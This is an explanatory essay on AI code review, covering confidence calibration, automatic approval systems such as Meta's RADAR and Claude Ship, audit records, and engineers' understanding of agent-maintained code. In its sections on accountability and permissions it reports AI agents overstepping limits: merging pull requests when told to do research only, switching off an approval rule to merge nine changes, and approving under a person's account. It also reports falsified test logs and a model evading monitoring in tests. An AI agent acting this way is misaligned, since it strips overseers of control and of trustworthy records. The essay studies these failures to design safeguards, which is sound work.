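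*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* examines whether models, like people in some experiments, overrate themselves most where they are weakest. Its charts show more overconfidence for weaker models and for rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. At a company with old COBOL modules, an AI reviewer could be least accurate on those modules without sounding any less sure.

The statistics are less convincing than the charts. The main correlation, 0.775, is between performance and the difference between two measures of confidence, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is positive, so that difference was larger where performance was better. The study also reports identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models, which suggests a mistake in at least one set. Part of the pattern may be purely statistical, because when a model gets almost everything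 wrong, its confidence can't be far below its accuracy.

### Correcting a model's confidence

A team can adjust a reviewer's confidence by comparing its earlier scores with how often it was right. If verdicts given with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, the software can display 70% instead. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found that this greatly improved the Brier scores, but mostly by moving every estimate close to the model's average success rate. Lin and colleagues found the same problem. When they averaged token probabilities over a whole bug fix, the corrected scores fell into at most three of ten confidence bands, and sometimes only one. Such scores can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose which fixes to check.

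Lin and colleagues got better results by using only the least certain token. Most of a revised function is routine, so averaging across its tokens hides the one decision that might be wrong. For bug fixes, the corrected scores then covered five to nine bands, with calibration errors of four to seven points. Calibration was harder when models carried out review comments. The largest CodeLlama model had an error of 21 points on this task, compared with four on bug fixes. One difference is that a comment often allows several good solutions, so a low probability may only mean that the model had more than one to choose from. Fitting separate corrections to groups of similar changes helped most on this task.

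These methods need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial products do not provide. A team that has only the confidence the model states can still compare it with the results of past reviews. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing a threshold for another model or kind of work, and recommend testing again after each update.

### Whether abstention should be routine

In *Code Review is a Conversation*, Tufano (2026) argues that AI reviewers should be able to do more than comment on faults. Their normal actions would include asking a question, requesting evidence such as a test, escalating a decision to a maintainer, and abstaining. Abstention looks like a failure in a system built to produce comments, but Tufano wants evaluations to credit it when the evidence is weak or the decision belongs to a person. She has not tested this proposal.

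Tufano defines abstaining as staying silent when a concern is weak, duplicates another comment or falls outside the reviewer's confidence. This spares developers many unhelpful comments, but they can easily mistake the silence for approval. If the orders module's reviewer doesn't report a vague suspicion about the empty list, the billing team loses its invoices. When a doubt could matter, the reviewer has to say that it can't judge the change and name someone who can, which is closer to escalating in Tufano's list.

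One objection to a reviewer that abstains often is that engineers will ignore it. If 80 of 100 reviews end with a note that the reviewer could not fully verify the change, engineers learn almost nothing from the note and will probably start approving those changes without reading them. Tufano recognises that too many comments are a burden, and that a reviewer which intervenes too seldom is of little use. Neither she nor the confidence studies measured how engineers respond to frequent abstentions, so the objection is plausible but untested.

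The wording of an abstention probably matters a great deal. If the AI reviewer writes "I could not see which modules rely on the 'not found' error, so ask the billing team", the engineer has a question she might settle in two minutes. If it gives only a general warning, she still has to do a full review, which takes 20 minutes.

The team can also limit how many changes people review. If it has ten hours a week for these reviews, it can take the 30 changes the AI reviewer is least confident about. The AI reviewer needs only good discrimination for this, because the team uses the order of its scores and not their exact values. But in a week with 50 doubtful changes, 20 would go through without human review.

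### Whether people do better

Human reviewers don't always pass what they can't judge to someone else either. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of what reviewers typically do when part of a change is probably not wrong but they can't verify it in time. Only 11.0% would ask another reviewer if a person had written the change, and 16.5% if an AI had, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the answers that the researchers could rank by strictness, 41.4% were stricter for AI-written changes and 11.7% were more lenient. Some respondents would ask the person who had prompted the AI to explain the uncertain part. These answers describe what reviewers believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

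People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work, and then to rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because writing the explanations had exposed gaps people had not noticed. The illusion was stronger for such devices than for facts or procedures.

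A software module is also a mechanism, so an engineer who has approved changes to the receipts module for a year may think she understands how it resends messages until a colleague asks her to explain it. Teams can therefore ask a reviewer to explain what the new code does in a particular case before she approves it.

It is less clear whether explaining helps an AI reviewer. In tests by Barkan and colleagues, several of the Claude Sonnet models became better at telling success from failure when they reviewed their finished work. But Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o rejected far more correct code when it had to explain its verdict.

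Barkan and colleagues cite research on answering trivia questions and interpreting drawings in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. They did not test people in their own experiments because paying programmers to attempt the long coding tasks would have cost far more.

### Testing a particular reviewer

A team can test whether its AI reviewer reports missing information by giving it changes that nobody could judge from the material supplied. For example, a change might make the receipts module wait 15 seconds instead of 10 before resending a message. This would prevent duplicates if the mail server takes 12 seconds to confirm, but customers would still get two receipts if it takes 20. The team prepares a version of the project for each case, with the server's response time recorded in a single file.

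Without that file, the two versions look identical, so any verdict is right for one and wrong for the other. The reviewer should reply that it can't judge the change without the server's response time. If it states a confidence level anyway, the only calibrated figure is 50%, provided the team uses both versions equally often.

The test needs three conditions, because a reviewer that always abstained would otherwise get full marks.

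| Material supplied | Right response |
|---|---|
| Everything the reviewer needs | A correct verdict |
| Everything except the decisive item | An abstention that names what is missing |
| Everything except an irrelevant file | A correct verdict |

Forty such pairs give 80 complete projects and 40 incomplete ones. A reviewer that abstains on 30 of the incomplete projects and eight of the complete ones has usually noticed when it lacked something. If it instead abstains on 30 of the incomplete projects and 60 of the complete ones, its rate is 75% in both groups, so its abstentions don't indicate whether a project is incomplete.

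The missing item should vary between pairs, and can be a requirement, a module that depends on the changed code, or a test result. The team has to remove the item from the version history too, or the reviewer may find it there. The team should also use its own unpublished code, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training, and repeat each case several times.

To check the software separately, the team adds a file of a type that the tool skips, then makes one of the tool's jobs fail, and looks for a notice of each in the review. Both notices should appear every time, because the software can report either event without judging anything.

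The team should also give some of the incomplete changes to its engineers, with the usual review time. If the engineers also approve changes they could not have judged, the team should require everyone who approves a change, human or AI, to list what they did not check.

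## Letting an AI reviewer approve changes

An AI reviewer that can approve pull requests has more authority than one whose comments are only advice, because an approval counts towards the conditions a change must meet before anyone can merge it. In a project that merges automatically, the approval may be the last step. Suppose the AI overlooks a fault that sends some customers two receipts. If it can only comment, the engineer who approves the change still has a chance to notice the fault. If the AI can approve the change itself, the fault may reach customers before anyone notices it.

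A team can also let an AI reviewer block changes but not approve them, so that its mistakes may delay good changes but never admit bad ones. The findings of Anthropic's AI reviewer neither approve nor block changes, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the reviewer in March 2026, described approval as "still a human call", but in November Anthropic released an agent that approves changes.

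### The stages of Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of automatic approval. It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges low-risk diffs. Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the amount of code in a typical diff merged by a person roughly doubled and the number of diffs per developer rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

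A diff goes through up to five stages:

1. **Authorship.** RADAR checks whether a person or a program wrote the diff and, if it was a program, which one.
2. **Eligibility.** It excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts) and anything that needs additional reviews. Meta must have admitted the program in advance. A human author needs a suitable job and a place in an on-call rotation.
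3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model ranks diffs by how likely they are to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. By default, only the safest 5% of diffs by people qualify. For most AI-written diffs the limit is the safest 20% or 50%.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each change into safe categories, such as formatting or removing unused code, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security flaws. It approves the diff only if every change is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk sends the diff to a person.
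5. **Final checks.** The diff must pass fixed automated checks. If a program wrote it, RADAR then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Once Meta has vetted a deterministic codemod, the diffs it produces need neither a risk score nor an AI review. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes a fully specified mechanical change, such as replacing an old function call throughout the code. One organisation within Meta set its risk limit for program-written diffs so loosely that it effectively relied on the AI review alone.

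### How a type of change earns permission

Many of the program-written diffs come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine code changes. Engineers give it runbooks, prepared prompts each for one type of change, such as removing unused code or moving to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

Each runbook must qualify separately before RADAR can merge its diffs without human review, up to a daily limit. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few diffs rejected by people or reverted (removed after merging), and had enough diffs merged for the record to be meaningful. With a strong record, the limit can rise to 2,000 diffs a day and the risk threshold can widen from the safest 20% to the safest 50%.

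A runbook can also lose this permission. Under the 60-day rule, one incident should disqualify it for 60 days after the incident. Meta can pause a runbook after an incident or block it permanently, so two runbooks that make identical changes can have different permissions. RADAR also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, to keep agents from changing the test infrastructure unsupervised.

Engineers earn trust in much the same way, but a good record at low volume is weaker evidence than it looks. By the method used above for repeated runs, after n diffs without an incident the true incident rate could still be as high as

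3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For 1,000 diffs that is 0.38%, which would mean nearly eight incidents a day at 2,000 diffs a day. Adams and colleagues do not give the minimum number of diffs. They also do not mention restarting the record when the model behind RACER changes, although a new model may carry out the same runbook differently.

### Which approvals people check afterwards

| Diff | Human review |
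|---|---|
| By a person, passes RADAR's first set of checks | After merging |
| By a person, also passes a stricter set | None |
| By RACER or another AI program, passes every stage | None, unless someone steps in during the delay |
| By a deterministic codemod | None for each diff, because Meta vetted the codemod |
| Any diff that fails a stage | Before merging, as usual |

Human authors can decline the automatic approval and wait for a colleague. Agents' diffs never get a later review once merged, so if RADAR approves one, perhaps nobody ever reads it. A review after merging can still correct a fault and teach a colleague how the code works, but by then customers may have encountered the fault. Adams and colleagues do not report how many of these later reviews took place or what reviewers found.

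### Why the results do not measure the reviewer's skill

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. Diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. These are Meta's own figures, and they are good evidence that a company can approve changes automatically on this scale without an obvious rise in failures.

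They do not show that the AI reviewer is good at finding faults, because RADAR takes only diffs that were unlikely to fail in the first place. Suppose eligible diffs would be reverted 0.5% of the time without any review and all other diffs 3% of the time. The ratio is then

0.5 / 3 = 1/6.

A reviewer that approved every eligible diff unread would achieve that ratio, which is lower than the one third that Meta reports.

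The risk score alone could account for much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate relative to the flagged diffs is

(40 / 90) / (60 / 10) ≈ 0.07,

or about one fourteenth, before anyone has reviewed anything. RADAR usually admits a much narrower group than the safest 90%.

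The published rates are per diff reviewed, including about 204,000 diffs that RADAR did not merge. If all the reverts came from diffs it did merge, and the comparison rate counts only merged diffs, RADAR's revert rate would be about 54% of the rate for other diffs, rather than a third.

Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This finding is more relevant to the AI reviewer's skill, but Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts assessed them.

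Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety. But the rates they report cover all the diffs together, which could hide a rise in failures after the change.

The figures for speed are also hard to interpret. The median time to close a diff supposedly fell by more than 330%, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably the figure means that diffs reviewed by people took several times as long. Simple changes would probably have closed faster than others even with human reviewers.

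Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs to RADAR at random. Meta could measure what the AI review contributes by taking diffs that had passed the other stages and randomly assigning half to people and half to the AI reviewer. Because incidents are rare, the comparison would need many diffs, but RADAR handles enough to make it feasible.

### Approval outside Meta

In 2026, other companies began selling AI reviewers that can approve changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready. This assessment does not count towards the merge rules, but administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that does, as a colleague's would. This option is off by default and in public preview. New commits cancel the approval, and administrators can limit Copilot's approvals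 to certain file paths. The online shop could therefore let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to payments.

Anthropic announced Claude Ship on November 23. Claude Ship combines the existing AI reviewer with an agent that repairs pull requests and another, Claude Approvals, that approves them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. The team writes the approval rules in plain language in a project file. The rules can, for example, allow routine changes but require a person to approve anything that affects customer data. If the project also merges automatically, a change can go in without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

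The rules take effect only from the project's default branch, the main shared version of the code, so an agent can't widen its permissions by editing its working copy. It could still propose a change to the rules, so the team should always require a person to approve changes to the rules file. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in a mode that only observes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* also quotes the company's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

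Cursor's version, described in *PR Routing & Approval*, also uses risk scores and policy files. When a change needs human review, it picks reviewers from the CODEOWNERS file or from those who recently changed the same files, though neither criterion shows that a reviewer understands the code.

PyTorch (2026), an open-source project for building neural networks, announced in May that it planned its own version of RADAR. This version will approve only changes by maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files. The limit makes sense because anyone, including an attacker, can submit code to an open-source project. Meta's RADAR avoids the problem by excluding open-source code.

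Early users report good results, but their samples are small for measuring rare failures. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent at the hosting company Vercel merges 58% of the pull requests in one large project without a human reviewer. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents at Customer.io after 500 approvals by AI. By the formula above, that is compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.76%. At that upper limit, a team that merged 230 such changes a week, about Vercel's pace, would average nearly two incidents a week.

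### How Anthropic approves its own changes

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains the process at the company that sells Claude Ship. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. One agent tests a change and another reviews it in a new context before the pull request exists. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on what they found, and a separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier finally decides how many people must approve the change. A Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives examples:

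| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The most dangerous code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the first does not. The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who may be the author.

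From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures. The number of reverts could still have risen. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 merged changes makes 50 reverts, while reverting 3% of 2,000 makes 60. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so using switches more often would lower the revert rate even if the code were no better.

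In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude. In his logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. But he may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

### Weighing approval by risk level

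The main argument for automatic approval is that human attention is scarce. If each review took ten minutes, people would need about 55,000 hours to review the diffs that RADAR merged, which is nearly a year's work for 28 engineers. That time is better spent reviewing payments code than deleted code, although Adams and colleagues did not measure how engineers used the time saved. Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they read the change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than people who approved each command by hand, but the company ran the test itself and did not cover code review.

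But a risk score can miss harmful changes. In Meta's example, the score did not flag 40% of the diffs that caused incidents. The change that lost the shop's invoices was small and replaced an error with an empty list. RADAR's AI reviewer counts improvements to error handling and defensive programming as safe, so it might well have approved that change. A confidence of 8 out of 10 would not have helped, since models are often confident when wrong. A wrong rating is more dangerous when it also decides whether anyone else reviews the work, because it can remove the person who might have corrected it. Anthropic, for instance, lets teams approve the security of their own projects if Claude rates the risk low enough.

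Small changes can also add up to a large one. When agents keep adding special cases to one function, as they did in *SlopCodeBench*, each addition may count as low-risk. An author can split a risky change into pieces that are each rated low-risk. A team could guard against both by counting automatic approvals for each module and having a person review the combined changes after, say, every fifty.

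Developers learn nothing about the code from a review they don't read, and this objection is harder to answer with better software. Wang acknowledges that building shared understanding is one of the two jobs of code review. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer whose team now needs only an AI approval to merge writes that reviewing was a great way to learn about less familiar parts of the system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. That does no harm as long as someone understands each part, but automatic approval may leave some parts that nobody understands.

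Adams and colleagues claim that the gain in speed at Meta currently outweighs the loss of shared knowledge. They base this on a network analysis but publish no results from it. The claim is plausible for RADAR's simplest work, since engineers learn little from reading changes that remove unused code. It is less plausible for Anthropic's low-risk category, which includes new internal features.

A team can recover some of this knowledge by having the engineer accountable for the module read a random sample of the changes an AI approved. Reading 50 out of 1,000 changes, at 20 minutes each, would take about 17 hours. She would stay familiar with the code, and the team could estimate how often the AI's approvals were wrong without relying on customers to notice the mistakes.

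## Recording which agent did what, under whose name

To read a sample of the changes an AI approved, an engineer first has to find out which changes those were. An auditor, or a colleague tracing a fault, needs more than that. Suppose the shop discovers in March that receipts arrive late because somebody lengthened the module's waiting time in October. The investigator has to establish:

- who made the change, and in which session if it was an agent
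- under whose authority the agent was working
- what information it had, including its instructions and notes
- what anyone checked, and on which version of the code
- who decided to accept the change.

GitHub records which account took each step. That identifies the person who acted only if nobody else, human or AI, uses her account.

### Approvals under the technical lead's name

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how agents used people's accounts at Bashi AI, a London start-up where he is the technical lead. Its software analyses confidential documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its code, it required each change to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before entering the main branch.

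From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into that branch met the rule, excluding those by a bot that updates outside libraries. But in 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, so agents had both worked on the change and approved it, under a rule meant to involve two people.

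Manji could trace the approvals to agents only because his computer still had transcripts of their sessions. He searched the transcripts for approval commands and matched those to GitHub's records. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a later investigator might have found only his name on the approvals.

Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes himself and had an agent submit them, and he left others to agents. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many changes went in without a human decision. The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but one engineer told Manji that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post.

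The evidence comes from one small company, and Manji directed the agents he was studying. No outside auditor has examined it. But the result is unflattering to him, which makes it easier to believe.

It is unclear how common the problem is. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 pull request histories, mostly from mid-2025, and found that people held almost all the authority to merge. But the study identified agents by account type and by names such as "copilot" or "devin", so it would have counted an agent using a person's account as a person. When automation merged a change, the logs recorded who carried out the merge but not who decided on it.

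Manji mainly proposes giving each agent its own account and counting only people's approvals. Separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, where permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. He therefore proposes listing only people in the CODEOWNERS file and requiring a code owner's approval for every change. Agents could still comment, and each review and merge would name the session that submitted it. People would have to record their decisions from accounts no agent can use; otherwise an agent could record a decision that nobody had made.

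He has not tested this arrangement, and three days after the study period his agents were still using his account. A team that wants AI approvals to count also needs separate accounts to distinguish them from its engineers' approvals.

### What each step leaves behind

Treude suggested tying responsibility to particular steps of the work. Farrag and Saber (2026) applied this idea in *Where Accountability Lives*, using the documentation of Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For each event, they looked up who may act, whose name is recorded, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. The table shows part of the result for Copilot's coding agent.

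| Event | Who may act | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | A person with permission to change the code | The assignment |
| Writing the change | The agent | A signed commit that names the agent as author and the person as co-author, with a link to the session log |
| Approving the change | Someone other than the agent and the person who assigned the task | A record that somebody submitted a review |
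| Merging the change | A person | A record of the merge |

Farrag and Saber found no mention, in any of the four tools' documentation, of a record showing that the person responsible for checking a change had done so. For example, GitHub's automated jobs by default run on an agent's pull request only after a person clicks to allow them, but the click leaves the same record whether or not that person read the code. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its PR Routing & Approval product can do the evaluation itself and record the result as an approval.

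The tools also attribute work differently. Copilot lists the agent first and the person second. Claude Code adds a line naming the model as co-author unless the user switches this off. It posts replies to reviewers under the person's own account, with a label in the text. A search that finds agents' work from one tool can therefore miss work from another.

Farrag and Saber studied documentation rather than what teams do, and it is easy to miss something in documentation. When other readers rechecked eight of their claims that a feature was undocumented, five were wrong. Their conclusion that nobody could establish seven months later who had endorsed a change also seems too strong. They based it on GitHub's audit log, which keeps entries for 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a comment. But Manji obtained the reviewer's account, the verdict and the approved version from the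 pull requests themselves. Those pull requests were at most twelve weeks old, so a team should test whether it can still retrieve these details from older ones.

### The parts of a usable record

| Part | Entry for the receipts change | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The receipts agent, session 212, working on a task from the module's owner | Which agent acted, and for whom |
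| Model and controls | The exact versions of the model, its tools and the approval rules | Whether the agent that acted was the one the team had tested |
| Instructions and memory | The request, and the versions of the instruction file and notes that the agent loaded | Whether it ignored an instruction or followed an outdated one |
| Commands and results | Each command with its time and result, and the version of the code it ran on | Whether the tests covered the code that customers received |
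| Human decision | The owner's own approval of that version, with a note of what she checked | Who accepted the change, and on what basis |

Compaction can drop some of the instructions during the session, so a copy of them is not enough. The log should also show when compaction happened and what text remained. Otherwise, an investigator may blame the agent for ignoring an instruction it no longer had.

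The version of the code matters because the code can change after somebody approves it. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI merged a chain of seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request, so six of the approvals no longer matched the code the agent merged. Tests of the altered versions began 8 to 11 minutes later. The merges broke no rule, because the company protected only its main and production branches, and an engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main branch. But GitHub's history shows seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with outdated approvals.

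Approvals can also come with conditions that the software doesn't enforce. One of the engineers approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how specific an approval should be. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server that names the recipient and the exact attachment, and the server has no such approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. The equivalent for code is an approval tied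 to one exact version.

No entry in the record can show what the approver understood. A note that she ran the module against a slow mail server is better evidence than a click on the approve button, because a colleague can repeat the test.

### Logs of actions and the agent's reasons

An investigator can also ask the agent why it made a change, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. Both are weaker evidence than a log of its commands, because the model may leave things out or be mistaken. In one experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the software running the agent changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so an honest agent would have reported success. A separate log of each test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

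OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Reviewers can still use an agent's stated reasons to help decide where to look in the log.

A log can be wrong too, and it matters which program writes it. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the software that runs the agent wrote the log. One of these, SWE-agent, rejects a reply if the model asks for several actions at once or requests an action with an invalid argument, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Sealing the log with a digital fingerprint shows only that nobody has altered it since the software wrote it, not that it was accurate to begin with. The researchers made another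 agent's software write falsehoods in 28 runs, and the seal was intact every time.

Careful reading often fails to reveal such gaps. The researchers removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 logs and asked three models whether the logs had been altered. Two models detected 49% of the altered logs. The third detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. Groups of three people detected 37%.

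Comparing the log with an independent one worked much better. A program outside the agent's control recorded every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. In tests on logs from GPT-5.5 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. The runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the method still needs testing on long projects.

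Software teams already have some independent records. On 1 October, a merge script at Bashi AI recorded that four changes had passed their tests, but GitHub's record showed that three had failed and the fourth had no test run before the merge. The script had read a summary of all the checks instead of the result of the required one.

### Permissions as the limits of a role

Permissions can stop an agent from going beyond its role, while a log can only show afterwards that it did. In August, Manji's team told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. By October, the agents' memory files contained 45 corrections of this kind, 35 of which were instructions with nothing to enforce them.

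The agents could switch off the controls they worked under. On 25 September, while the team was still introducing its approval rule, one of Manji's agents suspended the rule for administrators. The agent and its helpers then used administrator rights to merge nine pull requests before restoring the rule.

Such limits may still be necessary as models become more capable. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope.

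The receipts agent could have permission to edit its module, run the tests and open pull requests, but not to merge, change the approval rules or edit the billing team's contract tests. If its account can't merge, an investigator can rule out that it merged a change without searching its logs. Permissions don't show whether a change inside the module is sensible, and if they are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for help.

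Teams also have to watch the settings themselves. Farrag and Saber found 15 documented mechanisms that hold work back until a check takes place, and the documentation for 13 of them describes a way to leave them off or bypass them. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct past settings from his change log and the agents' transcripts. He now recommends recording every change to these settings, who or what made it, and why.

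### Logs that nobody has time to read

Complete logs may be too long for anyone to read. In a team of three, Manji's agents alone left 2,172 session files covering about a month of activity. More reading time might not help either, because readers in Dai and colleagues' study missed many alterations even in short runs.

Software can do much of this checking if the question is precise. Manji wrote a check that examines every merge for an earlier approval and an earlier passing test, both on the exact version merged. Checking 786 pull requests took on the order of a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run it regularly. Zhao advises deciding on the policy, the period, the records and the rule for a verdict before looking at the evidence. A single violation then disproves a claim such as "a person approves every change". Confirming the claim also requires records complete enough to rule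 out unlogged changes. If a log is missing, the right verdict may be that the claim can't be settled either way.

Such checks do not show whether it was wise to lengthen the receipts module's waiting time. To judge that, somebody needs to read only the sessions behind that change, provided the record links to them and the team has kept them. Transcripts deleted after 30 days would be no use to the shop's investigator in March. Keeping everything indefinitely is also risky, because logs can contain customers' data. Zhao therefore recommends storing only what the verdict requires in independent logs, and limiting access and storage time.

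Manji could have settled who decided on the 71 merges at Bashi AI by approving the changes he had decided on himself from an account his agents could not use. More logging of the agents' commands would not have settled it.

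## Whether a person can understand a module that an agent maintains

An approval from an account that no agent can use identifies the person who accepted a change to the receipts module, but it doesn't show whether she understood the change. If an agent maintains the module and she is responsible for it, the team has to decide how well she needs to understand the module and how she will learn it.

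| Level of understanding | Example from the receipts module | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the module promises | Every purchase produces exactly one receipt, even when the mail server is slow. | She states the promise, and who relies on it, without looking it up. |
| Predicting how it responds to a change | If the shop lengthens the wait before resending, duplicates will stop but lost receipts will go out later. | She writes down her prediction before anyone runs the change. |
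| Repairing it unaided | Customers get two receipts while the agent is unavailable, and she finds and fixes the cause. | A colleague plants a fault in a copy of the module and times her. |

A component is legible if the person accountable for it can explain it, predict how it will respond to a change and trace its faults within a stated time. Legibility requires the first two levels and the diagnostic half of the third. The time limit matters because most engineers could work out a small module in a month, but a shop that is sending duplicate receipts can't wait that long.

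### How engineers used to learn a module

Engineers used to learn a module mostly by writing it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) argues that writing code, even messy code, leaves developers with at least a partial mental model of it, while they can accept generated code without forming one. Colleagues also learned about the module by reviewing its code. When agents both write and review the code, somebody has to study the module deliberately to understand it.

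A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that many companies are moving in this direction. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe took part, of whom 325 finished. In their answers:

- 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written.
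- 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.
- 58% said developers understood the intent of the code but not every detail.
- 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far a change's effects would reach.

Understanding the intent roughly matches the first level in the table, and judging how far the effects reach belongs to the second. But 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many of the companies that use agents as reviewers must also have people read the code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers worry about review. The respondents were also judging their own understanding, which people tend to overrate.

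### Experiments on what people learn

To understand a module, an engineer needs general programming skill and knowledge of that particular module. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested general skill in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment published by Anthropic. They gave 52 Python developers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. None had used this library, which runs several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

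Developers who had used an AI coding assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who had not used it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was greatest in debugging. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some developers spent a long time writing questions to it.

The developers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who handed it all the coding finished fastest but averaged 39%, while those who had it generate code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86%. However, the developers chose these approaches themselves, and the 26 of them were split among six patterns of use, with about four people in each. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore treats only the average effect as causal and the differences between patterns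 as descriptive.

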